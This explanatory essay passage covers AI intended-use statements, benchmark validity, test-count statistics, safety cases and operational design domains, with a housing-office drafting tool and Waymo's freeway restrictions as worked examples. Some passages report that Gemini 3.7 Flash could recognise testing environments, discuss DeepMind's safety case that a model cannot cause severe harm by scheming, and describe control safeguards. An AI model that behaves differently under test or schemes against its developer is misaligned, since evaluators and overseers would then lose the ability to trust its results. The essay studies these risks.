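The review stops at 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better. The experts also recorded whether authors gave any evidence of validity, which is easier to provide than good evidence.

Even a well-designed test has a limited number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on those exact questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is less certain because the test questions might happen to be easy ones. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An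 intended-use statement is always about the wider set, because users will ask questions that weren't in the test.

Two tests with nearly the same name can also produce very different scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 30.4% on a private set of AutomationBench tasks, but Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported 62.7% on its own version, AutomationBench-AA. A business that saw only the higher figure would expect about twice as many successes as the private test found.

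*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that combining two sound studies doesn't automatically produce a sound conclusion, because the first study's finding may differ from the second's starting point. Companies selling AI legal research tools treated how the tools were built as evidence of how they performed. They advertised the tools as free of invented information because the tools looked up real documents, but a later evaluation found invented information in answers to more than 17% of queries.

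The housing office could make a similar mistake. The developer found a wrong date or sum in 30 of 1,000 drafts. Suppose the office plants errors in some drafts and its officers miss one in ten of them. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 3 in 1,000 letters sent with an error. That estimate is correct only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own and the office's emails resemble the developer's test letters. An officer may notice an appointment on 31 June at once but overlook one that is a week late. The office would get a more reliable figure by checking a sample of sent letters against its records.

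Evidence from actual deployments is mixed enough to justify that extra work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. The cases weren't a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against applying a result, without further evidence, to a setting with different oversight, incentives or risks. The neighbouring city, which sends its drafts automatically, could therefore learn little about its own letters from the office's results.

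NIST's framework covers these limits in an outcome called MEASURE 2.5. An organisation has to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. NIST also suggests defining the operating conditions for the validation and logging inputs whenever someone tries to use the system outside its validated range. The developer of version 2.1 could meet the documentation part with a short entry such as this invented one:

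> Our 1,000 test letters came from adults writing to landlords and utility companies in Ireland and the UK. Each letter dealt with one subject. We don't know whether the error rate holds for letters that raise several subjects, for scanned handwriting, or for records with missing dates.

A housing officer who often gets emails about both a leak and a rent bill now knows which cases to test first.

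### How many tests a claim needs

Some failures, such as giving wrong advice about a gas leak, are serious enough that a developer may want to claim they almost never happen. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed to support that claim.

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one case. The chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer sees no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

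(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If 300 tests produce no failures, they support a failure rate below 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the housing office would still send about six faulty replies a month if nobody caught them.

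Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it fails once, the developer would need about 4,740 tests in total to support the same claim.

Testing forty uses separately would take 120,000 tests. A person who spent three minutes checking each result would need 6,000 hours, or more than three and a half working years. That many tests is manageable when software can detect the failure instantly, such as by comparing a date with a record, but much less so when detecting it takes an expert, as with bad medical advice.

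Even 120,000 tests are too few to support a claim about all forty uses at once. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if every use failed slightly more than 1 in 1,000 times, about two of the forty would pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all forty, the developer could divide the 5% among them. Each use would then need about 6,680 tests without a failure, or about 267,000 in total.

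The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Ten rewordings of one email add little if the model gets them all right or all wrong for the same reason, so 3,000 tests made from 300 emails may support a bound closer to 1% than 0.1%. Repeating an identical test has the same limit, but it can reveal inconsistency. In comments to NIST in March 2026, researchers at Princeton noted that AI agents can be inconsistent when they repeat a task under identical conditions.

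To be representative, tests should be drawn, ideally at random, from the cases the model will handle in use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly identify when it was in a testing environment, although it couldn't get around the restrictions there. The person or program marking the tests can also make mistakes. If the marker misses half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 in 1,000.

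A developer can run fewer tests by pooling results from several uses, but the pooled results support a weaker claim. Suppose the developer runs 75 tests on each of forty uses and sees no failures. If people use the model equally often for each purpose, the 3,000 tests support an average failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The model could still fail 4% of the time on one use, because 4% of one-fortieth of all requests is 0.1% of the total. If that use is advice about gas leaks, this would be a serious danger that the average doesn't reveal.

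Pooling test results from different uses is reasonable when the uses share a likely cause of failure. For example, copying a date from a record into a letter is much the same task whether the letter is about a repair or an appointment, provided that the instructions and records have the same format. The developer has to argue that the uses are similar from how the system works, because a few tests of each use without failures can't rule out a difference between them. A developer that only wants to know the overall number of failures may also pool very different uses, but then the mix of tests has to match the mix of actual requests.

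### What people use general-purpose assistants for

The best-known study of that mix is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and other OpenAI researchers and academic economists. They sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, tutoring alone was about a tenth of all messages. Writing fell from 36% to 24% as people used ChatGPT more often to look things up. Programming made up only 4.2%.

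For the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) continuously sampled conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, during the spring. It used a classifier to label each conversation's purpose and what it produced. The most common results were explanations, documents and guidance. Personal use accounted for about 35% of these conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends, when emotional support, medical questions and investment advice were more common.

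The table compares these figures with how OpenAI described its GPT-6.2 models and how Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| What people used it for | Share | What the developer's description names |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: practical guidance | 29% of messages | Only "everyday work" and "your hardest projects" |
| ChatGPT: seeking information | 24% | The same |
| ChatGPT: writing | 24% | The same |
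| Claude: explanations | 17% of conversations | Not named |
| Claude: code and technical work | About 17% | Fixing bugs |
| Claude: documents and reports | 15% | Creating polished documents |
| Claude: guidance | 11% | Not named |

Anthropic's description names much of what people produce for work but omits explanations and guidance, which together make up 28% of conversations. Both might count as "everyday tasks", but that phrase is too vague to design a test from. OpenAI's "everyday work" is an odd fit for its consumer product, ChatGPT. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages about work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, based on 100,000 de-identified conversations.

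The comparison is rough because both sets of data are older than the models in the table and cover whole products, which may run several models. The studies also count different things, since a single Claude conversation can contain dozens of messages.

What these usage reports leave out matters more to anyone assessing safety. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that its data exclude Codex and the enterprise and education products, and so understate use at work and in education. Anthropic's reports also cover its API, but only traffic that comes to Anthropic directly. A product like the housing office's could be missing from either company's figures.

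Broad topics also don't show how much is at stake. An "explanation" may concern a joke or a biopsy result, and readers can't tell from the classifier's label whether anyone acted on the explanation. The labels may be wrong, too. For the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude itself answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, so errors in how Claude reads conversations would carry over into the results.

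How people work with the model also varies between products. In the chat app and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. An intended use of "writing articles" would cover both, but users of the chat app and Cowork have many more chances to correct a mistake.

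Tests don't always match actual use either. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) compared six common kinds of use with the benchmarks of the time. It found no benchmarks for reviewing someone's work or structuring data, and only weak ones for summarising and generating text.

Google scored zero for usage data in the 2025 transparency index, so outsiders can compare the four uses in Gemini 3.7 Flash's model card with the card's benchmarks but not with what people ask the model to do.

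### Rewriting the statement or discouraging the use

When people often use a model for something the statement omits, the developer should usually test that use before deciding what to write. If the model does well and users can notice or recover from its mistakes, the developer should add the use to the statement. Explanations are an obvious candidate for Anthropic because they are what people most often get from Claude. People will ask for them even if the statement leaves them out, but Anthropic will have one less reason to test them.

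The developer should discourage a use when the model fails too often for the harm involved, or when better accuracy wouldn't make the use acceptable. This applies whether the use is popular or rare, since even a rare use can involve many people. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a use that makes up 0.1% of ChatGPT's traffic involves 2.5 million messages. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then produce 2,500 failures a day.

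Developers first need to divide many uses into narrower ones. For example, "medical questions" includes both what a word in a hospital letter means and what dose of a drug to give a child. A developer might list explaining medical words as an intended use and discourage questions about children's doses by having the product direct parents to a pharmacist. Refusing every medical question would be simpler, but it would turn away people with harmless questions and might send some of them to worse sources.

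A deployer can make the same decisions with a much smaller sample. Suppose the tool drafts replies to 6,000 emails in a month, and the housing office reads 300 of those emails. It finds 45 about noisy neighbours, which its write-up doesn't mention, and 24 about rent reductions, which the write-up excludes. The noise complaints are 15% of the sample, or about 900 a month. The office should test the tool on these complaints, checking especially what the drafts reveal about the neighbours, and add them to the write-up if the results are good.

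The 24 emails about rent reductions are 8% of the sample, and the true share is probably between 5% and 12%. The office's reasons for excluding them still hold, however often tenants ask. But the exclusion isn't working, so the office should change the product to pass these emails to an officer without a draft. It can then read another 300 emails to see whether the change worked.

The mix of uses also changes over the year. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer that sampled usage only in May would give tax too little weight in its tests and might leave it out of the statement.

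## Using the statement in a safety case

A developer that has matched its stated uses to test results can try to use them in a safety case, which is an argument that its model is safe. The statement of use sets the limits within which that conclusion is supposed to hold. If the statement is vague, a reader can't tell what the developer has concluded, however good the tests are.

### Claims, evidence, context and assumptions

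Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the parts of these diagrams. A rectangle contains a claim, which is a sentence that can be true or false. A circle contains a reference to evidence, such as a test report. A context element defines a term in the claim or limits where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold, but that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

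Authors need to record context because no claim has "universal validity", as SCSC puts it. SCSC's main example is an industrial press that is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant. Three context elements point to documents on the press's design, its operation and the plant. The argument would no longer cover the same press if the owner moved it to a school workshop.

The housing office could set out an argument for its drafting tool in the same way. The figures are invented.

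| Element | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 20 letters a month reach tenants with a wrong date or sum. |
| Context | Version 2.1 of the model. 6,000 emails a month, in English, about repairs, rent payments and appointments. An officer checks every draft. |
| Evidence | In the developer's test, 30 of 1,000 drafts had a wrong date or sum. In the office's trial, officers missed 1 in 10 planted errors. |
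| Assumption | Officers catch the model's own errors as often as they caught the planted ones. |

The estimate is 6,000 × 3% × 10% = 18 letters, just under the limit. A change in the context can undo this.

| Change in the context | Effect on the top claim |
|---|---|
| The tool sends its drafts without a check | The estimate rises to 6,000 × 3% = 180 letters, so the office's own evidence contradicts the claim. |
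| Some of the emails are in Polish | The developer never tested Polish, so the office has no estimate. It can run a test or limit the claim to English. |
| Version 2.2 replaces version 2.1 | The test results describe the older version. SCSC gives this as an example of evidence that may not be relevant. |
| Officers ask the tool who qualifies for a lower rent | A count of wrong dates and sums misses the main harm, so the office needs a different claim. |

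In the first three rows, the office could keep the wording of its claim and not notice that it now meant something else.

When the evidence falls short, SCSC advises the author to look for more and, if there isn't any, to narrow the claim and recheck every claim above it. But a claim like "The system is safe on Tuesdays" is too narrow to justify putting the system into service. If the office claimed safety only for one-line emails about appointments, the claim might well be true, but the office would have no safety argument for most of its letters.

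### Limits that readers take for facts

The riskiest entry in the office's argument is "An officer checks every draft", because readers can understand it in two ways. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) found that the main definitions of GSN don't settle whether a context element asserts a fact about the system in operation, identifies what the argument is about, or merely points to a document. He imagines two people reading the same description of how a system operates. One takes it as a limit on what the argument covers and sees nothing to check, while the other takes it as a fact about how people will use the system and assumes that the reviewers have confirmed it, so nobody checks it.

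Readers can mistake a statement of intended use for evidence that its conditions have been met. A developer that writes "for use with human review" may mean only that its test results don't apply without review, but a buyer can easily conclude that somebody has arranged the review and found that it works.

Graydon proposes that context should only define terms, and that readers should be able to replace each term with its definition. In his version of a safety case for an insulin pump, "routine use" means following the user's guide to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. Anything that could turn out to be false needs its own place in the argument, usually as a claim with evidence. The housing office would therefore use context to define a checked draft as one in which an officer has compared every date and sum with the record. It would make a separate claim that officers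 do this.

A sample of 50 letters is too small to support that claim. Suppose a supervisor looks up 50 sent letters in the system's logs and finds that an officer checked all of them. By the 3/n calculation used earlier for failure rates, up to 6% of all letters could still have gone out unchecked. At 6%, the estimate would rise from 18 faulty letters a month to about 28, which is over the limit.

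The developer has no access to those logs, so it can't support the claim itself. Adelard, which makes software that engineers use to draw safety cases, notes that an explicit assumption can mark a question that another party has to settle. The developer of version 2.1 could list "someone who knows the records checks each draft" as an assumption. Each deployer would then have to replace it with a claim and evidence of its own, and the argument is incomplete until the deployer does so.

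A context element can also hide a missing test. SCSC warns against using context for information meant to support the claim. An invented example of this error is the entry "intended for customer service, where it gives reliable answers". The first half limits the use, but the second half is a performance claim, for which the developer should provide a test result.

### Operational design domains

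Developers of driverless cars rely on a more demanding statement of use, the operational design domain. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a safety case, the developer must show that an automated function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context, which the domain often describes. The domain can support this argument when its conditions are measurable, the system can detect that it is leaving them, and the system has a safe fallback.

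The operating limit "daylight, on dry roads, inside the business park" is measurable, because a tester can reproduce each condition and a shuttle can check its clock, rain sensor and position. Experts traditionally write such limits by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for deriving them from data alone. The method might suit a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee every condition, but the data would cover only conditions already recorded.

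A system needs a monitor to detect when it is leaving the domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes one for AI agents. The monitor estimates the state of the world from sensor data, and a separate rule decides whether the agent is still inside the domain. If the estimate is uncertain, the system keeps a wider margin, but the decision is always yes or no so that auditors can trace it. When the agent is outside the domain, all guarantees that depend on the domain lapse, even if the agent could physically do the job. The domain can include rules as well as physical limits, so a robot that is able to move through a crowded hospital corridor is still outside its domain at an hour when hospital policy forbids it.

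The fallback is what the system does when it reaches the boundary. A driverless car might pull over, or hand control to a person if there is one at the wheel.

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that developers extend these domains to general-purpose models, so that auditors would know where to look for hazards. Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its developer intended. For example, a driverless car is meant to get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Evidence that a use is inside the domain therefore doesn't show that the use is harmless.

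### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, narrowed its domain repeatedly in 2026. The first change followed a problem with the fallback. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a car on a faster road could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a letter from NHTSA. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

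The next problem arose on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to NHTSA. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* records that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

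Waymo's cars entered construction zones again in November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars drove into a construction closure on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that rides on city streets continued, and that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.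 On 28 November, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the driverless cars were still off freeways.

Waymo had in effect replaced a limit that its cars couldn't reliably detect with one that they could. A car's map may not show that a road crew closed a lane with cones an hour ago, but it does show which roads are freeways. The new limit is cruder, because it also rules out freeways with no roadworks, but the cars can keep to it. Waymo can also impose it on the whole fleet. It owned every car affected by the flood recall, for instance, so it didn't have to persuade thousands of owners to install the change.

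The domain can expand again only with evidence. Before lifting its ban, California wants Waymo to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. The state is probably responding to Waymo's return to freeways in June, nine days after it began updating the software.

### What a sentence in a model card lacks

"Not for safety-critical use" has none of the three features. It doesn't include a measurable condition. The model has no way to detect what depends on its answer, and it answers as usual if someone uses it for safety-critical work.

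Software can detect breaches of some limits more easily than others. The subject of a request usually appears in the request itself, so Claude Fable 5's biology filters have both a detection method and a fallback. The text often doesn't show who is asking, where they are or who will check the answer, so limits on these are harder to enforce. A model can detect that an email is about a gas leak, but not whether an officer will read the reply. For many products, the human check matters most to safety, and the model has little ability to detect whether it happens.

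The developer of an open-weight model also can't do what Waymo did in November. People run their own copies, so a new exclusion in the card doesn't change any copy already in use.

### Four tests for a statement

A statement of use should pass four tests before a safety argument relies on it:

1. Someone who knows the facts about a use can tell whether it is inside the limits.
2. Evidence covers what is inside.
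3. Something makes the limits hold in practice.
4. Someone updates the statement when the system, its users or the evidence changes.

Waymo's limit to roads other than freeways does well on all but the second. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all its driverless miles with riders, and an argument about city streets should use the figure for city streets alone. The two figures are probably close, since Waymo expanded onto freeways only in 2025.

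In one AI safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. The company limited the argument to "internal deployment". Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

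The phrase fails the first test because the reviewers couldn't tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or whether "internal" meant all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also didn't know whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. So nobody can say whether the evidence covers everything the phrase includes. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need great stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers countered with the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. That example is much more relevant if internal deployment includes the engineers who release Android than if it includes only a few researchers with no access to products.

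Google controls its employees' access and could enforce almost any limit it chose, but the published case doesn't specify the oversight that would enforce this one. It also doesn't specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers considered this omission a fundamental problem because Google is working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, since they also make a model more useful.

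The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of these details may exist inside the company. They praised the argument for being unusually explicit, but couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. Google could fix the statement fairly easily by listing the teams, tools and approvals itself.

The rule against safety-critical work in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 would be harder to fix.

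| Test | The rule against safety-critical work |
|---|---|
| Can one tell whether a use is inside? | Only in clear cases. A hospital is outside the limits, but the manager of a warehouse full of wine can't be sure. |
| Does evidence cover what is inside? | Not as a whole. Everything from a hotel laundry to a toy shop could be inside, and general gains in following safety instructions don't cover each of them. |
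| Does something make it hold? | Mostly the customer's good faith. A robot's camera may not distinguish a hospital trolley from a hotel one. |
| Does someone update it? | Google wrote this rule for the robotics card but took most of the acceptable-usage text from a card eight months older. |

To repair the rule, Google would have to keep track of how its customers use their robots as those uses change. Updating is a difficulty for safety cases in general. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI.

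### How much harm comes from out-of-scope use

A short calculation shows why it matters so much whether something makes the limits hold. Let s be the share of uses that are in scope. Let h_in be the chance that one in-scope use causes serious harm, and h_out the same chance for an out-of-scope use. The average harm per use is then

H = s·h_in + (1 − s)·h_out

Suppose that 95% of uses are in scope, that h_in is 1 in a million, and that h_out is at most 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. These numbers are invented. Counting in millionths:

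H ≤ 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 0.95 + 5 = 5.95

The average is therefore at most about 6 serious harms per million uses, and at that maximum, out-of-scope use accounts for 84% of the harm (5 / 5.95). At 100 million uses a day, in-scope use would cause about 95 serious harms a day, and the 5% of uses that the developer had ruled out would cause up to 500.

Now suppose the developer had started without any exclusions. It would have had to report a risk of up to 6 in a million. If it then writes an out-of-scope list that covers the dangerous 5%, it can truthfully claim a risk of 1 in a million for intended uses. But if nobody changes what they do, the same number of people get hurt.

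Making the intended uses safer wouldn't help much either. If the developer halved h_in, the upper limit on H would fall only from 5.95 to about 5.5 in a million. Halving the out-of-scope share, from 5% to 2.5%, would bring it down to about 3.5.

To find out how far the share has to fall, call it u, so that u = 1 − s. In millionths, the upper limit is

(1 − u) × 1 + u × 100 = 1 + 99u

To keep this under 2, u has to be less than 1/99, or about 1%, so four in every five out-of-scope uses would have to stop. By the 3/n calculation, a random sample of 300 uses with none out of scope would support the claim that the share is below 1%. The developer can take such a sample only if it or its deployers can see the uses, and if the statement is clear enough to show which are out of scope.

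The developer also needs evidence for the h_out figure. By the same 3/n calculation, it would need about 30,000 trials without serious harm to show that out-of-scope use causes such harm less than once in 10,000 times. A developer has little reason to run that many trials of something it tells people not to do. But without a limit on h_out, the formula shows only that H is at most about 5%, which is useless in a safety case. The developer therefore has to study the uses it excludes or show that they hardly ever happen.

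An exclusion lowers the risk only if it changes what people do. A written exclusion may be enough for some careful deployers, especially if it gives a reason, but no study has measured how many people it deters. The housing office's own rule didn't stop tenants from asking about rent reductions. Technical and contractual enforcement can change behavior when a written exclusion doesn't. The safety case should include the share of out-of-scope use before and after the developer introduced enforcement.

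## Arguing for safety when the model has no fixed purpose

The housing office can argue that its drafting tool is safe because it knows what the tool is for. The developer of version 2.1 can't make that argument, because the same model also writes code, plans holidays and answers questions from the public. Safety researchers have proposed four other approaches, though none covers every harm. The developer can argue that each product is safe separately, argue that the model is too weak to cause a given harm no matter who uses it, rely on safeguards that screen every request, or divide the work of making the safety argument with its deployers.

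### Arguing about one product at a time

When companies use a general model in many fields, Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different fields. Khlaaf's precedent is aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements, not a "generic" vehicle for every kind of transport. Khlaaf therefore considers it unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

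An assessor using this method describes each hazard under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, protected characteristics such as age or language, and assets such as data or money. One hazard for the housing office might be that a tenant who reads little English misses an appointment because a letter gives the wrong date. A general entry such as "inaccurate output" would not show that this tenant is less likely than others to notice the mistake and phone the office.

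When a model's use is known, testers can also look for specific problems to fix. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient, and the model would have made one in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the doctors who had treated the same patients. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for sudden changes, the rate fell to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate. Testing the model on a general medical exam would probably not have revealed the problem.

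Habli and colleagues propose a layered safety case. The top layer covers ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next layer is an argument about the whole system, and the lowest contains arguments about the models inside it. At the system level, the developer has to show that the system stays safe outside its defined operating context as well as within it, so declaring a use out of scope isn't enough.

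In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, people can't meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their best example is phishing. An email that urges a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline may be honest. If it isn't, the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use the output, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

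The exceptions are outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. The essay originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction but still thought that refusing to make any such images was often justified despite the drawbacks.

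This approach is weakest against the most severe misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs access to a capable model, and it doesn't matter which product provides it. Fifty housing offices could write excellent safety cases for their drafting tools without making that help any harder to get. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the information was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. They also argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. The second point is still persuasive, but the first is weaker now that a leading developer treats its models as able to give significant help.

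*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that context matters. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill. Habli and colleagues similarly maintain that a model can't produce harm on its own, because making a weapon also takes a person with hostile intentions and the right materials. But they regard some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, as concerning in any context, and want developers to ensure with high confidence that models don't behave this way. A developer can't control strangers' intentions, so part of its safety argument has to be about the model.

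### Arguing that the model isn't capable of the harm

If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, its developer can argue that it is safe in that respect without listing its intended uses. Researchers call this an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a model whose stated operating context is open-ended use by many people.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps:

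1. Testers list ways in which a user, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. They design safe "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans.
3. They train the model on the tasks, for example with human demonstrations, in case it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.
4. They show that it still fails.
5. They argue that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it or connect it to new software.
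6. They argue that they are about as good at finding dangerous plans as the people who might try them.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute applied this approach to cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) starts with ways a model could increase cyber risk, derives proxy tasks from them, and specifies how to test the model on those tasks. It then connects the results to the claim that the model's abilities don't pose an unacceptable risk. The template helps readers see which claim fails if a test turns out to be badly designed.

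A developer making an inability argument still has to say who can do what with the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people can train the model further and may give it new abilities. Keeping the weights private lets the developer continue testing after release and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. "Available only through our API, with no further training by customers" would therefore support the argument much better than "for writing and coding".

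The sixth step is hard to prove, because no team can think of every plan or piece of software that people might build around a model. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. A model that fails even those is probably far from being able to do the task itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, question how strong any such argument can be without a full understanding of the model, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models.

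The argument also weakens as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated it practical and potentially strong, but gave it a low score for how well it would work with very powerful systems. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. One of their proxy tasks was using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for casual online work. Developers now sell models for browser use. A model that completes this task isn't necessarily dangerous, but its developer can no longer cite failure at the task as evidence that the model is harmless.

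Two leading developers can no longer rely on the argument that their models are incapable of contributing to some of the worst harms. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the company's critical capability levels in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as meeting its CB-1 threshold, which covers models that could substantially help a person with only basic technical knowledge make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic describes Haiku as a model for work such as summarising, which does not suggest weapons, so a safety argument based on that description would miss the danger.

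Developers still use inability arguments for higher thresholds. Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 does not meet CB-2, the next threshold for chemical and biological weapons, partly because stronger models don't meet it either. That comparison works well if the smaller model is weaker at everything relevant. But Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was part of one test. Anthropic answered that Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and did poorly on long, open-ended research tasks. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on tests of Haiku itself, which were all automated because Anthropic used human experts and participants only for its most advanced models.

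### Relying on safeguards that screen requests

When a model is capable of helping with a weapon, its developer can try to prevent it from helping anyone and argue that its safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. It resembles an inability argument, except that the testers attack the model and its safeguards together. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. These safeguards don't depend on the customer's stated purpose, so a filter can block the same dangerous question in a housing chatbot and a programming tool.

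The developer must keep the weights secure, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filters. Control arguments therefore don't suit open-weight models, but they let a developer match its safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the filters it had used for Opus 5, but gave the more capable Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also restrict some biology research that could do good as well as harm.

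Screening everyone in the same way mostly burdens harmless users, because very few people are dangerous. Suppose that 100 in every million requests seek help with a weapon, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless requests. For every million requests, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 in every 100 flagged requests would be harmless. These figures are invented, and the real share of dangerous requests is probably much lower, which would make the harmless share of flagged requests even higher.

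A developer can reduce this drawback by finding out who its users are. In October 2026, Google initially gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Finding such flaws is the defenders' job, and a filter designed to stop attackers would hinder them. The safety argument can then rely on the users' purpose, but the developer has to verify it. Writing "for security professionals" on a model card would not have the same effect, since an attacker could ignore it.

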